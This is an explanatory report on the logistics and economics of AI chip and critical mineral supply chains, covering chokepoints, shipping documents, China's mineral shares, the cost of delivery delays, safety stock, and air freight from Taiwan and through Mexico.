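# Security and Logistics of AI Chip and Critical Mineral Supply Chains

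## How AI hardware and critical minerals reach their buyers

AI chips are processors designed to train and run artificial-intelligence models. American companies design most of the leading ones, factories in East Asia make nearly all of them, and buyers install them in data centres around the world. Critical minerals are minerals that a government lists as economically or militarily important and at risk of supply disruption. A few go into the chips and many more into the equipment around them. Most of these minerals cross several borders between the mine and the factory that uses them.

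Both supply chains run through chokepoints, which are passages, facilities or suppliers that handle much of the supply and are hard to replace. A chokepoint can be a strait, one company's packaging line, or a ministry that issues export licences (government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country). Whether a disruption at a chokepoint stops supply or only makes it more expensive depends a good deal on the cargo.

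### The chip: wafer, package, rack

Companies that sell AI chips under their own names usually have other companies make them. Nvidia, the largest designer, buys wafers from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) and Samsung, memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and assembly and testing from contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). These suppliers buy most of the raw materials, so there is at least one company between the chip designer and the sellers of the minerals in its product.

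Production starts with the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC makes many of these dies on each wafer. Separately, the three memory makers stack memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC then sets the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon layer that wires them together, in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot make those connections densely enough.

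Making an AI chip takes months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that fabrication of the logic die happens about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. The memory has to be on hand when packaging begins. A flight across the Pacific takes less than a day, so most of a chip's lead time (the time from placing an order to receiving usable goods) passes before a carrier picks it up.

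Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity and memory became the bottleneck. In 2025 the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI chip designers can get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but there are few other buyers to outbid for HBM. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. Epoch infers these shares from revenue, prices and chip specifications, so the exact percentages are less certain than the order of the bottlenecks.

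Contract manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards, build the boards into AI servers, and fit the servers into racks, cabinets that are shipped and installed as single units. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation connects 72 graphics processors and 36 central processors and needs liquid cooling. PortCalls' *Dimerco lists six supply chain pressures shaping AI logistics* summarises advice from the freight company Dimerco, which says a fully equipped rack can approach $4 million. Dimerco cites one project that moved 320 racks on a tight timetable; at that price, the cargo would have been worth nearly $1.3 billion. Crated racks can be too large for some aircraft and trucks. They may also have to arrive in a set order because builders finish a data centre room by room.

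### Who hands what to whom

The server maker, as the shipper, prepares a commercial invoice and a packing list. The invoice states the goods, the price and the buyer, and the packing list gives the weight and contents of each crate. The server maker hands the crates and papers to a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport and often owns no aircraft. The forwarder books space with an airline, which issues an air waybill that is both a receipt for the goods and the contract to carry them.

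Forwarders often combine several customers' cargo and use two waybills. The house waybill, between the shipper and the forwarder, names the real sender and receiver. The master waybill, between the forwarder and the airline, typically names the forwarder as sender and the forwarder's agent as receiver. An airline can therefore carry a rack whose buyer is not named on the master waybill.

Before the goods leave, the exporter or its forwarder files an export declaration, citing a licence if they need one. In the destination country, a customs broker files the import entry for the importer, giving the tariff code, value and country of origin. Once customs releases the goods, a trucking company delivers them to the consignee, the receiver named in the transport document, who signs a delivery receipt.

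The consignee may not be the end user. Some of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers, system integrators and distributors, so the hardware can change owners more than once before it reaches the company that will run it. For controlled goods, the seller may ask for an end-user statement, a signed commitment about who will use the equipment, where and for what purpose. Invoices and waybills record the sale and shipment but not how the goods are later used, so verifying the commitment requires an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that the exported goods are in the place and with the party the exporter stated.

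### The mineral: ore, concentrate, metal, part

The germanium in an American fibre-optic data cable may have been mined in the United States, exported in zinc concentrate, and imported again after refining. Concentrate is ore that has been crushed and sorted until it is mostly the wanted mineral, and the zinc concentrate from a mine in Alaska contains some germanium as an impurity. According to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), some of this concentrate goes to a refinery in Canada, which recovers the germanium as dioxide and tetrachloride. A company in Quapaw, Oklahoma, makes tetrachloride for optical fibre from imported and recycled germanium.

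A shipment of mineral concentrate involves much the same parties as the rack, except that the shipper is a mine or trader and the consignee is a smelter. The documents differ more. A shipping line issues a bill of lading, which can serve as title to the goods, so its holder can sell the cargo while it is still at sea. Buyer and seller settle the price using an assay certificate, which records a laboratory's measurement of how much metal the concentrate contains. A certificate of origin often accompanies the cargo as well.

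A mineral's origin gets harder to trace with each stage of processing. According to the US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026), the United States imports rare-earth compounds and metals from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia, but these were made from concentrates and intermediates from Australia, China and elsewhere. Gallium is also hard to trace. Canada supplied 28% of US gallium metal imports in 2021–24 and Germany 16%, yet neither country now produces primary gallium. They presumably sold metal that they had refined or recycled, much of it originally from China.

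Rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar elements, go through more steps than most minerals. Miners extract and concentrate the ore, chemical plants upgrade it and separate it into individual oxides, and other plants turn the oxides into metal, then alloy powder, then magnets. Separation is the technical core of this process because the elements behave so alike, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks mineral markets. Mines outside China do not help a magnet maker much if the concentrate still has to go to China for separation.

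### What the minerals do in a data centre

The main AI processor is a silicon device wired with copper and small amounts of metals such as tungsten and tantalum, and attached with tin solder. Gallium is mostly used in nearby components, as gallium arsenide or gallium nitride in lasers, power electronics and radio circuits. Integrated circuits account for 73% of US gallium consumption (Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*), but this category includes defence and telecommunications parts as well as those for high-performance computers. Losing gallium would hurt the electronics industry badly, but would not by itself stop TSMC from making logic dies.

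Germanium goes mainly into fibre optics and infrared lenses, with a smaller amount used as a gas in some chipmaking. Antimony is used in flame retardants for cable and circuit-board plastics, and in lead-acid batteries and ammunition. The motors in hard drives and cooling fans use rare-earth magnets. Copper carries the power, and the IEA estimates that it makes up around 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables.

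Producers need some materials that never reach the buyer. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and flush equipment. Refiners use sulphuric acid to dissolve copper, nickel and cobalt out of ore and to process rare earths. A shortage of helium or acid can stop a plant that has plenty of silicon or ore. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 Middle East conflict disrupted supplies of both helium and the sulphur used to make the acid.

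### Who produces them

China leads in all four minerals that recur in disputes over chips, but the size of its lead and the supply chain stage at which it leads vary by mineral.

| Mineral | What the share measures | China's share | Other producers | Price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Primary low-purity output, 2025 | 99% | Russia, Japan | $580 per kg |
| Germanium | Refined metal, 2025 | Largest producer; no reliable figure | Belgium, Canada, Germany, Russia | $4,100 per kg |
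| Antimony | Mine output, 2025 | 36% | Russia 29%, Tajikistan 20% | about $55 per kg |
| Magnet rare earths | Refined output, 2025 | about 85% | Malaysia, United States | varies by element |

China has a near-monopoly on gallium production and could produce more, since Schnebele puts its capacity at 1.6 million kilograms a year against output of 900,000. Its share of antimony is lower, but the 36%, calculated from the tonnages in Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*, covers only mining, and China supplied 66% of US antimony oxide imports in 2021–24. Nobody outside the trade knows China's share of germanium production, since most producers do not publish their output and Tolcin found the available estimates hard to verify. China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US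 minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

China refined 91% of magnet rare earths in 2024. Its share fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% by 2025, as new American projects came online and Malaysian output rose, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, gives 84% from the same data. Elsewhere the IEA still puts China's share above 90%, which fits the earlier years better. China's share is lower in mining, at around 60%, and higher in magnet production, at 94% in 2024. China mines only a few per cent of copper and cobalt ore but refines 47% of the copper and 76% of the cobalt.

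### Two cargoes compared

A cargo's value per kilogram largely determines whether it goes by air or sea. A $4 million rack weighing 1.5 tonnes would be worth about $2,700 per kilogram, which is far more than antimony and vastly more than any ore, but less than germanium. At a round figure of $5 per kilogram, long-distance air freight adds about 0.1% to the cost of germanium, under 1% to gallium, and 9% to antimony. Copper and concentrates need ships and railways, but the common assumption that chips go by air and minerals by sea is unreliable for the minor metals.

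Those metals also ship in tiny volumes. The United States imported about 25,000 kilograms of gallium metal in 2025, roughly one shipping container's load, for some $15 million, about the price of four racks. An exporting country could cut off this supply completely by refusing export licenses, but a congested port is unlikely to, because buyers could fly the metal in at little expense.

AI chips depend on as few suppliers as gallium does. TSMC dominates advanced fabrication and packaging, and three companies make the memory. A data-centre owner can switch from Nvidia's chips to AMD's, but both designers depend on TSMC and the same memory makers. Buyers have a wider choice of companies for final assembly.

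Minerals vary more in how easily they can be replaced. Organic compounds or hydrated aluminium oxide can replace antimony in some flame retardants. Silicon can replace gallium arsenide in some phone amplifiers and competes with it in solar cells, but in many defence circuits nothing works as well as gallium arsenide. According to the IEA, germanium has few alternatives in high-performance fibre. Gallium and germanium are by-products, so new supply is slow to appear even when prices are high. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, holds about 50 grams of gallium per tonne on average, which is too little to justify opening a mine for the gallium alone.

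### Transshipment, re-export and diversion

Goods can pass through a third country in three ways that look the same to an observer at the airport. One is transshipment, which means moving goods through an intermediate port or country on the way to their destination. For example, a rack might change planes in Singapore on its way from Taiwan to Germany. This is usually lawful and routine.

Re-export means sending goods from one foreign country to another. For example, a distributor in Malaysia might take delivery of the rack and later sell it to a buyer in Indonesia. US rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so this second sale may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. The sale is legal if it has the licence or doesn't need one.

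Diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination or user that the export rules forbid. Either of the other two can conceal it, for instance when the Indonesian buyer is a front for a company in China. It can also happen without a border crossing, if the distributor sells to a forbidden user in its own country.

### Four ways a delivery fails

Late deliveries of AI hardware cost far out of proportion to the freight bill, because contractors, power and buildings sit idle until the missing rack arrives. Dimerco estimates that a two-day delay to a single server shipment causes losses in the millions, but its estimate may be high because it sells a service that prevents such delays.

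In spring 2026, gallium and the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. The IEA estimates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, because each car contains so little. A manufacturer will absorb that increase and keep producing, but a refiner whose largest single cost has become sulphuric acid is less able to absorb price increases.

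Goods can go to a buyer that a government's rules prohibit. Only that government considers this a failure. The seller has been paid and the buyer has its chips, so neither has a reason to complain. Diverted cargo is therefore harder to notice than late or missing cargo, and someone has to look for it.

Sometimes goods do not arrive at all. China's germanium metal exports fell from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 in the same months of 2025. After China imposed controls on seven heavy rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers cut output or shut plants for a time. China later granted licences and exports recovered, so the episode looks like a delay in the trade statistics, even though it stopped production at plants that had run out of magnets. Whether a delay stops production depends on a buyer's days of cover, meaning how long it can keep operating from stock without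 deliveries. American gallium users held an estimated 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025 and had consumed 19,000 during the year, so they had enough for about 65 days on average. A buyer with that much stock would nearly run out if a licence took two months, and would have to stop production if it took three.

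## What delay and unreliable delivery cost

A late delivery can cost money in three ways. The money already paid for the cargo earns nothing while the cargo waits. The goods may lose value as they age, as computers do when faster ones come out. The buyer also loses whatever the goods would have produced. This lost output is the largest cost for an AI rack and starts on the first day of delay, but for a container of copper it is usually zero until the buyer's stock runs out.

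### A rack that arrives late

Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs). Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for rented computing, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $3.99 million per rack. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) puts the price at just under $5 million, based on recent purchase orders for a few racks, and adds that the largest buyers pay less. The calculation here uses $4 million. At $5 million, the interest and ageing costs would be a quarter higher, and the lost rent would not change.

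Interest is the easiest cost of delay to estimate. Borrowing costs differ a lot between Google and a start-up that runs on debt, so any single rate is an assumption. At 8% a year, interest on $4 million is about $880 a day.

The value that equipment loses by ageing during a delay is harder to estimate. Large cloud companies write off AI servers over four to six years, according to Data Gravity, and an even write-off over five years comes to about $2,200 a day. But this is an accounting convention, and GPUs held their value better than that in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents for every GPU model it tracked 9% to 143% above what an even six-year decline would imply. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. A rack delayed in late 2026 is therefore probably losing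 little or no value. If supply catches up with demand, the loss will return, possibly in steps, as each new generation of chips goes on sale.

Rental prices can be used to estimate the value of output lost when a rack is missing. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) collected posted prices for the B300, the same generation of chip as in the GB300 rack. The median price per GPU-hour in early November was $9.32 on demand and $5.02 for capacity reserved in advance. A rack supplies 72 × 24 = 1,728 GPU-hours a day, so it would earn about $8,700 a day at the reserved price, or about $12,900 at the on-demand price if customers used it 80% of the time. The owner of a missing rack saves roughly $340 a day in electricity (140 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour), so the net loss is about $8,300 to $12,500 a day.

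These rental prices are rough estimates and change quickly. Sarı's index leaves out privately negotiated contracts, and it could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings. Akash Network gives an August median of $7.98 on demand, so the price rose about 17% in three months. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 for late November, which would make the loss even larger.

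Adding the three costs together would double-count, because the rent pays for the interest and the ageing. Interest, an even write-off and Data Gravity's estimate for data-centre space and power come to about $3,900 a day. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a GB300 rack at $2.31 per chip-hour, or about $4,000 a day. At the reserved price, a rack earns a little over twice what it costs to own. The rest is profit that exists because computing is scarce, and the owner of a late rack loses that too.

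Some owners lose less than the full rent. A company that uses the rack for its own research may be able to do the work later, and then lose only the interest and any value the rack loses as it ages. An owner might also recover some of the rent by running the rack for a few extra days at the end of its life, but those days are worth less. The older A100 rents for $1.94 an hour, about a fifth of the B300's on-demand price.

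### When it pays to fly

Suppose flying the rack saves 25 days over sending it by sea. The crated rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes. Air freight from Taiwan to the United States cost NT$357–387 per kilogram in October, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI業搶貨！航空運價急漲一成 長榮航：還有調升空間* (2026), a Taiwanese press report. At about NT$32 to the dollar, the flight costs at most $22,000. The extra cost of flying is less than that, because sea freight would also cost something.

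A container holding 25 tonnes of copper is worth about $304,000 at the 30 November price of $12,175 a tonne (Investing News Network, *Copper's Sharpest Monthly Decline Since 2011*, 2026). Cobalt usually leaves the Democratic Republic of Congo as hydroxide, a powder that is about 30% cobalt. Buyers pay a percentage of the metal price for the cobalt inside, and Duan and Desai found that this percentage had reached 100% in China (*Costs of EV battery material cobalt hydroxide jump on Congo export restrictions*, 2025). At that percentage and a metal price of $44,300 a tonne (Investing News Network, *Cobalt Market Forecast*, 2026), the 7.5 tonnes of cobalt in a 25-tonne load are worth about $332,000, or somewhat less if the powder is damp.

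| | GB300 rack | Copper, 25 tonnes | Cobalt hydroxide, 25 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $4,000,000 | $304,000 | $332,000 |
| Interest over 25 days, at 8% | $22,000 | $1,700 | $1,800 |
| Ageing over 25 days | $0–55,000 | none | none |
| Output lost over 25 days | $208,000–314,000 | none while stock lasts | none while stock lasts |
| Air freight | $22,000 or less | $125,000 | $125,000 |

The saved interest alone roughly covers the cost of flying the rack. With the lost rent included, flying pays for itself in less than three days. Flying the metals, even at $5 per kilogram, less than half the Taiwan rate, costs about 70 times the interest it saves.

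Price swings matter more to a metal's owner than interest does. Copper fell by almost 16% in November, so a container stuck at sea for the month lost about $57,000 in value, while interest came to about $2,000. *Cobalt jumps 33% ahead of Congo export ban* (Canadian Mining Journal, 2026) reports that cobalt rose from $33,080 to $43,855 a tonne within days of Congo announcing a new export ban. That rise added about $80,000 to the value of a container. Delay exposes the owner to these swings but doesn't make a loss more likely than a gain, and copper traders can hedge against them on the futures market.

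### How economists measure the cost of time

The sums above need a price for everything. Economists have tried to infer the cost of time from what traders do.

Hummels and Schaur (2013), in *Time as a Trade Barrier*, used exporters' choices between air and sea freight to infer the value of faster delivery. They combined sailing times with US import records from 1991 to 2005, which show how each product travelled and what the freight cost. If one extra day at sea shifts as much cargo to air as a cut in air freight charges equal to 1% of the goods' price, then a day is worth 1% of the price. They estimated that each day in transit has the same effect as a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1%, and that parts and components are the most sensitive to time.

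For a $4 million rack, that range works out to $24,000 to $84,000 a day, roughly two to ten times the rent the rack would earn. The estimate is probably too high for racks. A day's delay can cost a large share of a cheap component's price, because the component can hold up a machine worth hundreds of times as much. But a rack accounts for most of the value of what it holds up. By Data Gravity's figures, the hardware is 88% of the cost of getting a rack running in an existing building.

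The method also works best for goods that sometimes fly and sometimes sail. If a cargo always goes the same way, the choice gives only a minimum or maximum value for a day saved. For racks and copper, these limits are too loose to be much use. Flying a rack shows that saving a day is worth at least $880, or 0.02% of the rack's price. Sending copper by ship shows that saving a day is worth less than about $5,000 per container, or 1.6% of the copper's price.

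*Trading on Time* (Djankov, Freund and Pham, 2010) measured how delays in getting goods out of a country affect how much it exports. It used a World Bank survey in which 345 freight forwarders and officials estimated how long a standard 20-foot container takes to get from a factory in each country's largest business city onto a ship. The estimates ranged from 5 days in Copenhagen to 116 in Bangui, in the Central African Republic. Paperwork, inspections and clearances took up about three-quarters of the time, and poor roads and ports accounted for the rest.

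Rich countries have both fast ports and a lot of trade, so a plain comparison would mislead. Djankov and colleagues therefore compared pairs of similar countries in the same trade agreement, such as Argentina and Uruguay, selling to the same importer. Their equation has this form:

ln(Xj / Xh) = λ × ln(Tj / Th) + other terms

Xj and Xh are the two countries' exports to that importer, Tj and Th are their export times in days, and the other terms cover income, distance, language and similar factors. λ is the percentage change in exports for a 1% change in time, and the estimates range from about −0.3 to −0.5. Exporting took 27 days in the median country in the sample, so one more day increases export time by 3.7% and, if λ is −0.35, reduces exports by about 1.3%. Djankov and colleagues estimate that a day's delay has the same effect as moving the country about 70 kilometres further from its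 customers.

Causation could still run the other way, because a country that exports a lot has more reason to speed up its customs. To address this, the study examined landlocked countries and counted only delays in the neighbouring country on the way to the port, which a small exporter can hardly influence. The effect was larger there, with λ around −1, but the result comes from a small group of countries, and 60% of the pairs were in Africa.

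This study doesn't fit AI hardware or minerals well. The container in the survey held goods such as yarn, clothing or coffee, and it went by sea. The estimate also depends on buyers being able to buy elsewhere. A clothing importer can switch to a country with faster customs, but Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, and few places can build AI servers in the numbers Taiwan does. When buyers can't switch, trade may hardly fall even though delay costs them a lot.

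The survey also asked for the longest time each step might take. Djankov and colleagues tried to separate slow delivery from unpredictable delivery but could not, because countries with long average times nearly always had long maximum times too (the correlation was 0.92). A company that plans its own stock can easily tell the two apart.

### Why unreliable delivery needs more stock than slow delivery

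Safety stock is the extra stock a buyer holds in case demand runs high or a delivery comes late. The standard formula is:

SS = z × √(L × sd² + d² × sL²)

- SS is the safety stock, in tonnes.
- z sets how much risk the buyer accepts. At 1.65, the stock lasts until the next delivery about 95% of the time.
- L is the average lead time, in days.
- d is the average amount used per day, in tonnes.
- sd is the standard deviation of daily use, a measure of how much it varies from day to day, in tonnes.
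- sL is the standard deviation of the lead time, in days.

The first term under the root comes from uncertainty about how much the factory will use during the wait. The second comes from uncertainty about how long the wait will be, because the factory uses another d tonnes on each extra day.

For example, a factory might use an average of 100 tonnes of metal a day, with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, and wait an average of 30 days for deliveries, with a standard deviation of 3 days. Variation in daily use contributes 30 × 20² = 12,000 to the variance, and variation in lead time contributes 100² × 3² = 90,000. The square root of their sum is about 319, and multiplying that by 1.65 gives a safety stock of 527 tonnes, a little over five days' use.

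If the standard deviation of the lead time rises from 3 days to 10 while the average stays at 30, the safety stock rises to about 1,660 tonnes. If the average instead rises to 40 days and the standard deviation stays at 3, the factory needs only about 537 tonnes, 10 more than at the start.

The longer route keeps another 1,000 tonnes of metal in transit at any moment, and someone has to finance them. For copper, that is about $12 million of metal and nearly $1 million a year in interest, close to the $1.1 million a year that the extra safety stock would cost on the unreliable route. But the unreliable route is riskier for a buyer who doesn't adjust the safety stock. If the factory keeps its 527 tonnes, its chance of running out before a delivery is 30% on the unreliable route, while on the longer route it stays at about 5% as long as the factory orders ten days earlier.

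The formula works for ordinary delays, which vary around a stable average and are largely unrelated to one another. It doesn't fit a closed strait, which delays every ship at once, and it fits an export ban even less. Congo's first ban on cobalt exports lasted almost eight months, and the factory above would have needed more than 23,000 tonnes in stock to get through it.

### When stock runs out

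While stock lasts, an interruption costs the buyer some interest, staff time and perhaps a higher price for replacement material. Once stock runs out, each further day of interruption costs the factory a full day's earnings. If an interruption lasts T days and the buyer has C days of stock, the factory loses T − C days of output, or none if T is less than C.

Suppose the copper factory holds 30 days of stock and earns $150,000 a day after paying for its materials. A 45-day interruption would stop production for 15 days and cost it $2.25 million. Another 15 days of stock would prevent that loss but cost nearly $1.5 million a year in interest, so it pays only if the factory expects such an interruption at least once every 18 months or so. Many companies will reasonably take the risk.

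Minor metals are much cheaper to stockpile. A year's supply of gallium for every American user would cost about $11 million at 2025 prices, plus less than $1 million a year in interest. But buyers have to get the metal before the interruption starts.

Buyers may not receive goods until long after an export ban ends. Congo stopped cobalt exports in February 2025 and lifted the ban on 16 October. *Asian cobalt market to stay supported in Q1* (Chen and Loke, 2026) reported in January that administrative hurdles had held up shipments and that, according to one trader, none could reach China before mid-March. The trip takes 45 to 55 days, according to a Chinese buyer in S&P Global's *Cobalt supply delays from DRC spark uncertainty in Asian, European markets* (2025). The last cargoes from before the ban would therefore have arrived around April 2025, so a ban of almost eight months meant roughly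 eleven months without new deliveries.

Chinese refiners got through this better than many traders had expected. Analysts at Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, a price-reporting company, told Investing News Network that refiners had filled the gap with Indonesian material, recycled batteries and stocks of cobalt metal, which they dissolved. Many in the market had underestimated how much cobalt China held. The price of cobalt in hydroxide still more than quadrupled between February 2025 and January 2026, from $5.60 to $25.60 per pound.

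Data-centre builders rarely keep spare racks, because each one costs $4 million and in most years loses value in storage. A builder without spares loses output from the first day of a delay.

### One missing part

A rack also can't run without its supporting equipment. Data Gravity prices a unit that pumps coolant through a single rack at about $32,000. If that unit is late, the interest on it comes to $7 a day, but the idle rack loses at least $8,300 a day, which exceeds the unit's price within four days.

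A delay to a part that many racks share can cost much more. PortCalls reports Dimerco's warning that one late component can push back installation, commissioning (the testing before a data centre opens) and the opening date. If all 320 racks in the project Dimerco described had to wait for the same transformer, they would lose about $2.7 million a day at reserved prices. Dimerco also claims that a two-day delay to a single shipment can cost millions. That is plausible for a shared part like the transformer but not for a single rack, because it would take roughly 80 to 120 idle racks to lose $2 million in two days.

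The more parts an installation needs, the more likely it is that at least one will be late. If delays are independent and each of 50 parts has a 99% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 95% each, it falls to about 8%. The true odds of a complete delivery are somewhat better, because parts share ships and customs offices and so tend to be late together. A builder can improve the odds cheaply by ordering the small parts early and keeping spares, since a spare cooling unit costs only about $2,600 a year in interest.

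## Air freight and the assembly route for AI servers

AI servers reach American data centres by two main routes, and both usually begin in Taiwan. On the direct route, a Taiwanese company builds the server or the whole rack, and a cargo plane carries it across the Pacific. On the other, the company sends servers and components to a factory in Mexico, where workers assemble and test the racks, and trucks then take them over the border.

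### The route through Mexico

Mexico exported $46.9 billion of servers to the United States from January to May 2026, slightly less than Taiwan did, according to Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026). In May, Mexico exported more than Taiwan. It now supplies roughly 40% of the AI data centre servers that the US imports, though Channel Insider got the last two points from a newsletter that cites the Financial Times.

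S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) gives a much larger figure of $82.9 billion for server exports in the first half of 2026, with about 94% of such exports going to the United States. The two figures almost certainly cover different products, because otherwise Mexico would have shipped about $31 billion to the United States in June, more than three times its monthly average for January to May. Channel Insider also mentions a broader category, servers and related hardware, which made up almost a fifth of Mexico's $317 billion of exports in those five months, or around $60 billion. That is easier to reconcile with the half-year total, so the $46.9 billion is probably the narrower count.

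Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025. These imports were worth about a third as much as its server exports. Adding the imports and exports together would count many of the same chips twice. The trade figures also don't show how much of a finished server's value comes from work done in Mexico.

Taiwanese companies have invested a little over $1.6 billion in Mexican factories since 2020, a small sum next to $46.9 billion of exports in five months. Final assembly evidently needs little capital and can move fairly quickly if tariffs change. Chip production can't move that quickly, so closing the Taiwan Strait would also leave the Mexican factories without chips.

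### The flight across the Pacific

High-tech goods filled the equivalent of 46 wide-body freighters a day from Asia to North America between January and April 2026, according to data from the consultancy Aevean in the Journal of Commerce (2026). Their volume rose 70% from a year earlier, while e-commerce volume fell 12%. Most of these goods flew direct instead of changing planes at an Asian hub, because shippers want as little handling as possible.

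Aevean found that high-tech volume from Taiwan grew 276%. James Evans of Cathay Cargo gave a lower figure of nearly 120% for Taiwan's high-tech exports in the first five months (STAT Times, *Is AI boom redrawing the global air freight map?*). The two figures may cover different destinations or units. Either way, freighter capacity out of Taiwan rose only 7% in the first half (Journal of Commerce, 2026, using Aevean's data), so AI hardware must have taken space from other cargo.

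Freight is such a small part of an AI server's price that a company shipping cheap clothes will give up its air cargo space long before a company shipping server racks does. In 2025 AI-related goods made up 53.5% of the value of air trade but only 7% of the weight, according to *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025* by IATA, the airlines' trade association. These figures are based on 42 countries with about 37% of world trade.

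IATA also found that 56% of the trade in servers, by value, and more than 99% of the trade in memory chips went by air. The other 44% of the server trade includes servers trucked from Mexico as well as those sent by ship.

### What aircraft, airports and building sites can take

A rack is more than two metres tall, but the hold under a passenger cabin takes cargo only up to about 1.6 metres high, so whole racks have to fly on the main deck of a freighter. Matthew Cox, chief executive of the shipping line Matson, told investors that half of all air freight flies in passenger aircraft, according to Supply Chain Dive. Those aircraft can carry boxed chips and single servers, so a manufacturer using the Mexican route has more kinds of aircraft to choose from than one flying whole racks.

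At 1.8 tonnes per crated rack, a Boeing 747 freighter with a payload of 110 to 135 tonnes could lift 60 to 75 racks, if they fit on the floor. Dimerco's 320-rack project would have needed five or six such aircraft. That is a large job for a single customer, but only about an eighth of one day's high-tech traffic across the Pacific.

Airport handling is harder to judge. Dimerco said that AI and semiconductor shipments had filled Taipei's air cargo hub to capacity in July, according to Inside Retail Asia's *Asia's air cargo market is no longer defined by e-commerce* (2026). Dimerco also told STAT Times that aircraft between Asia and the United States were about 90% full. These claims indicate a tight market, but Dimerco sells access to scarce space and gave no figure for how long cargo waited.

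Racks are also fragile. Dimerco inspects and photographs them before pickup and fixes shock and tilt indicators to the crates. If an indicator has tripped, the buyer has a reason to test the rack before signing for it. Cathay Pacific uses software to work out how its staff should load and secure sensitive equipment.

Insurance can limit how many racks fly together. A cargo policy usually caps what the insurer will pay for any one aircraft or truck. Sixty racks at $4 million each are worth $240 million, so a shipper may have to buy extra cover or split the load between flights even when one aircraft has room. The airline's liability would cover little of a loss, because the Montreal Convention, the main treaty on the subject, generally limits it to 26 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit) per kilogram, or roughly $65,000 for a lost rack.

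Thieves can rarely reach cargo in flight, so most of the theft risk is in trucks, yards and warehouses. The Mexican route includes a longer road journey, and S&P Global Market Intelligence lists better security among the things Mexico needs to keep its role. Escorts, tracking devices and restrictions on overnight stops reduce the risk but add cost and make trips harder to schedule.

The final constraint on delivery is the construction schedule. Dimerco uses hubs in Singapore and San Francisco so that equipment arrives in the order the builders need it. A rack may therefore spend weeks in a warehouse until its room is ready, so the total time from factory to site can overstate how long transport takes.

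### Capacity and rates before and after the Gulf war

Air freight was getting cheaper before the war. In 2025 airlines added capacity slightly faster than demand grew, and their yields (revenue per unit of cargo carried) fell 1.5%, according to IATA figures in Aviation News' *International Air Transport Association*. The freight analytics firm Xeneta put the average spot rate, the price for immediate shipment, at $2.73 per kilogram that November, 5% lower than a year earlier, Supply Chain Dive reported.

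On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel struck Iran, and the fighting that followed closed most of the region's airspace. Doha, Dubai and Abu Dhabi suspended flights, and the world immediately lost about 12% of its air cargo capacity, according to Xeneta data in Logistics Update Africa's *Air cargo outlook uncertain as Middle East tensions escalate* (2026). FreightWaves' *2026 air cargo rates could rise 15% due to Iran war impacts* (2026) cites the consultancy Rotate's estimate that the initial loss was close to 20%.

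Capacity losses were very uneven across regions. In March, Middle Eastern capacity fell 52.4% year on year, while Asia-Pacific airlines' capacity rose 5%, according to IATA figures reported by Aviation Business News. IATA's *Air Cargo Market Analysis March 2026* (2026) shows that global capacity fell 4.7%. Xeneta compared April's rates with those of the pandemic but found that the capacity limits were largely regional this time, Payload Asia reported.

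The war affected server shipments from Taiwan to California mainly through the price and supply of fuel, since those flights go nowhere near the Gulf. Cyprus Mail's *Air cargo demand rises 7.7 per cent as fuel costs squeeze carriers* (2026) reports that by September jet fuel cost 103.4% more than a year earlier. Dimerco said in Food Logistics' *AI, Semiconductor Demand and Fuel Volatility Keep Asia-Pacific Freight Capacity Tight* (2026) that fuel constraints had led some airlines to carry lighter loads or to replace 747 freighters with smaller 777s. The Journal of Commerce (2026) reported that the average spot rate from Hong Kong to Chicago rose 46%, from $4.81 per kilogram in the last week of February to $7.01 in early May.

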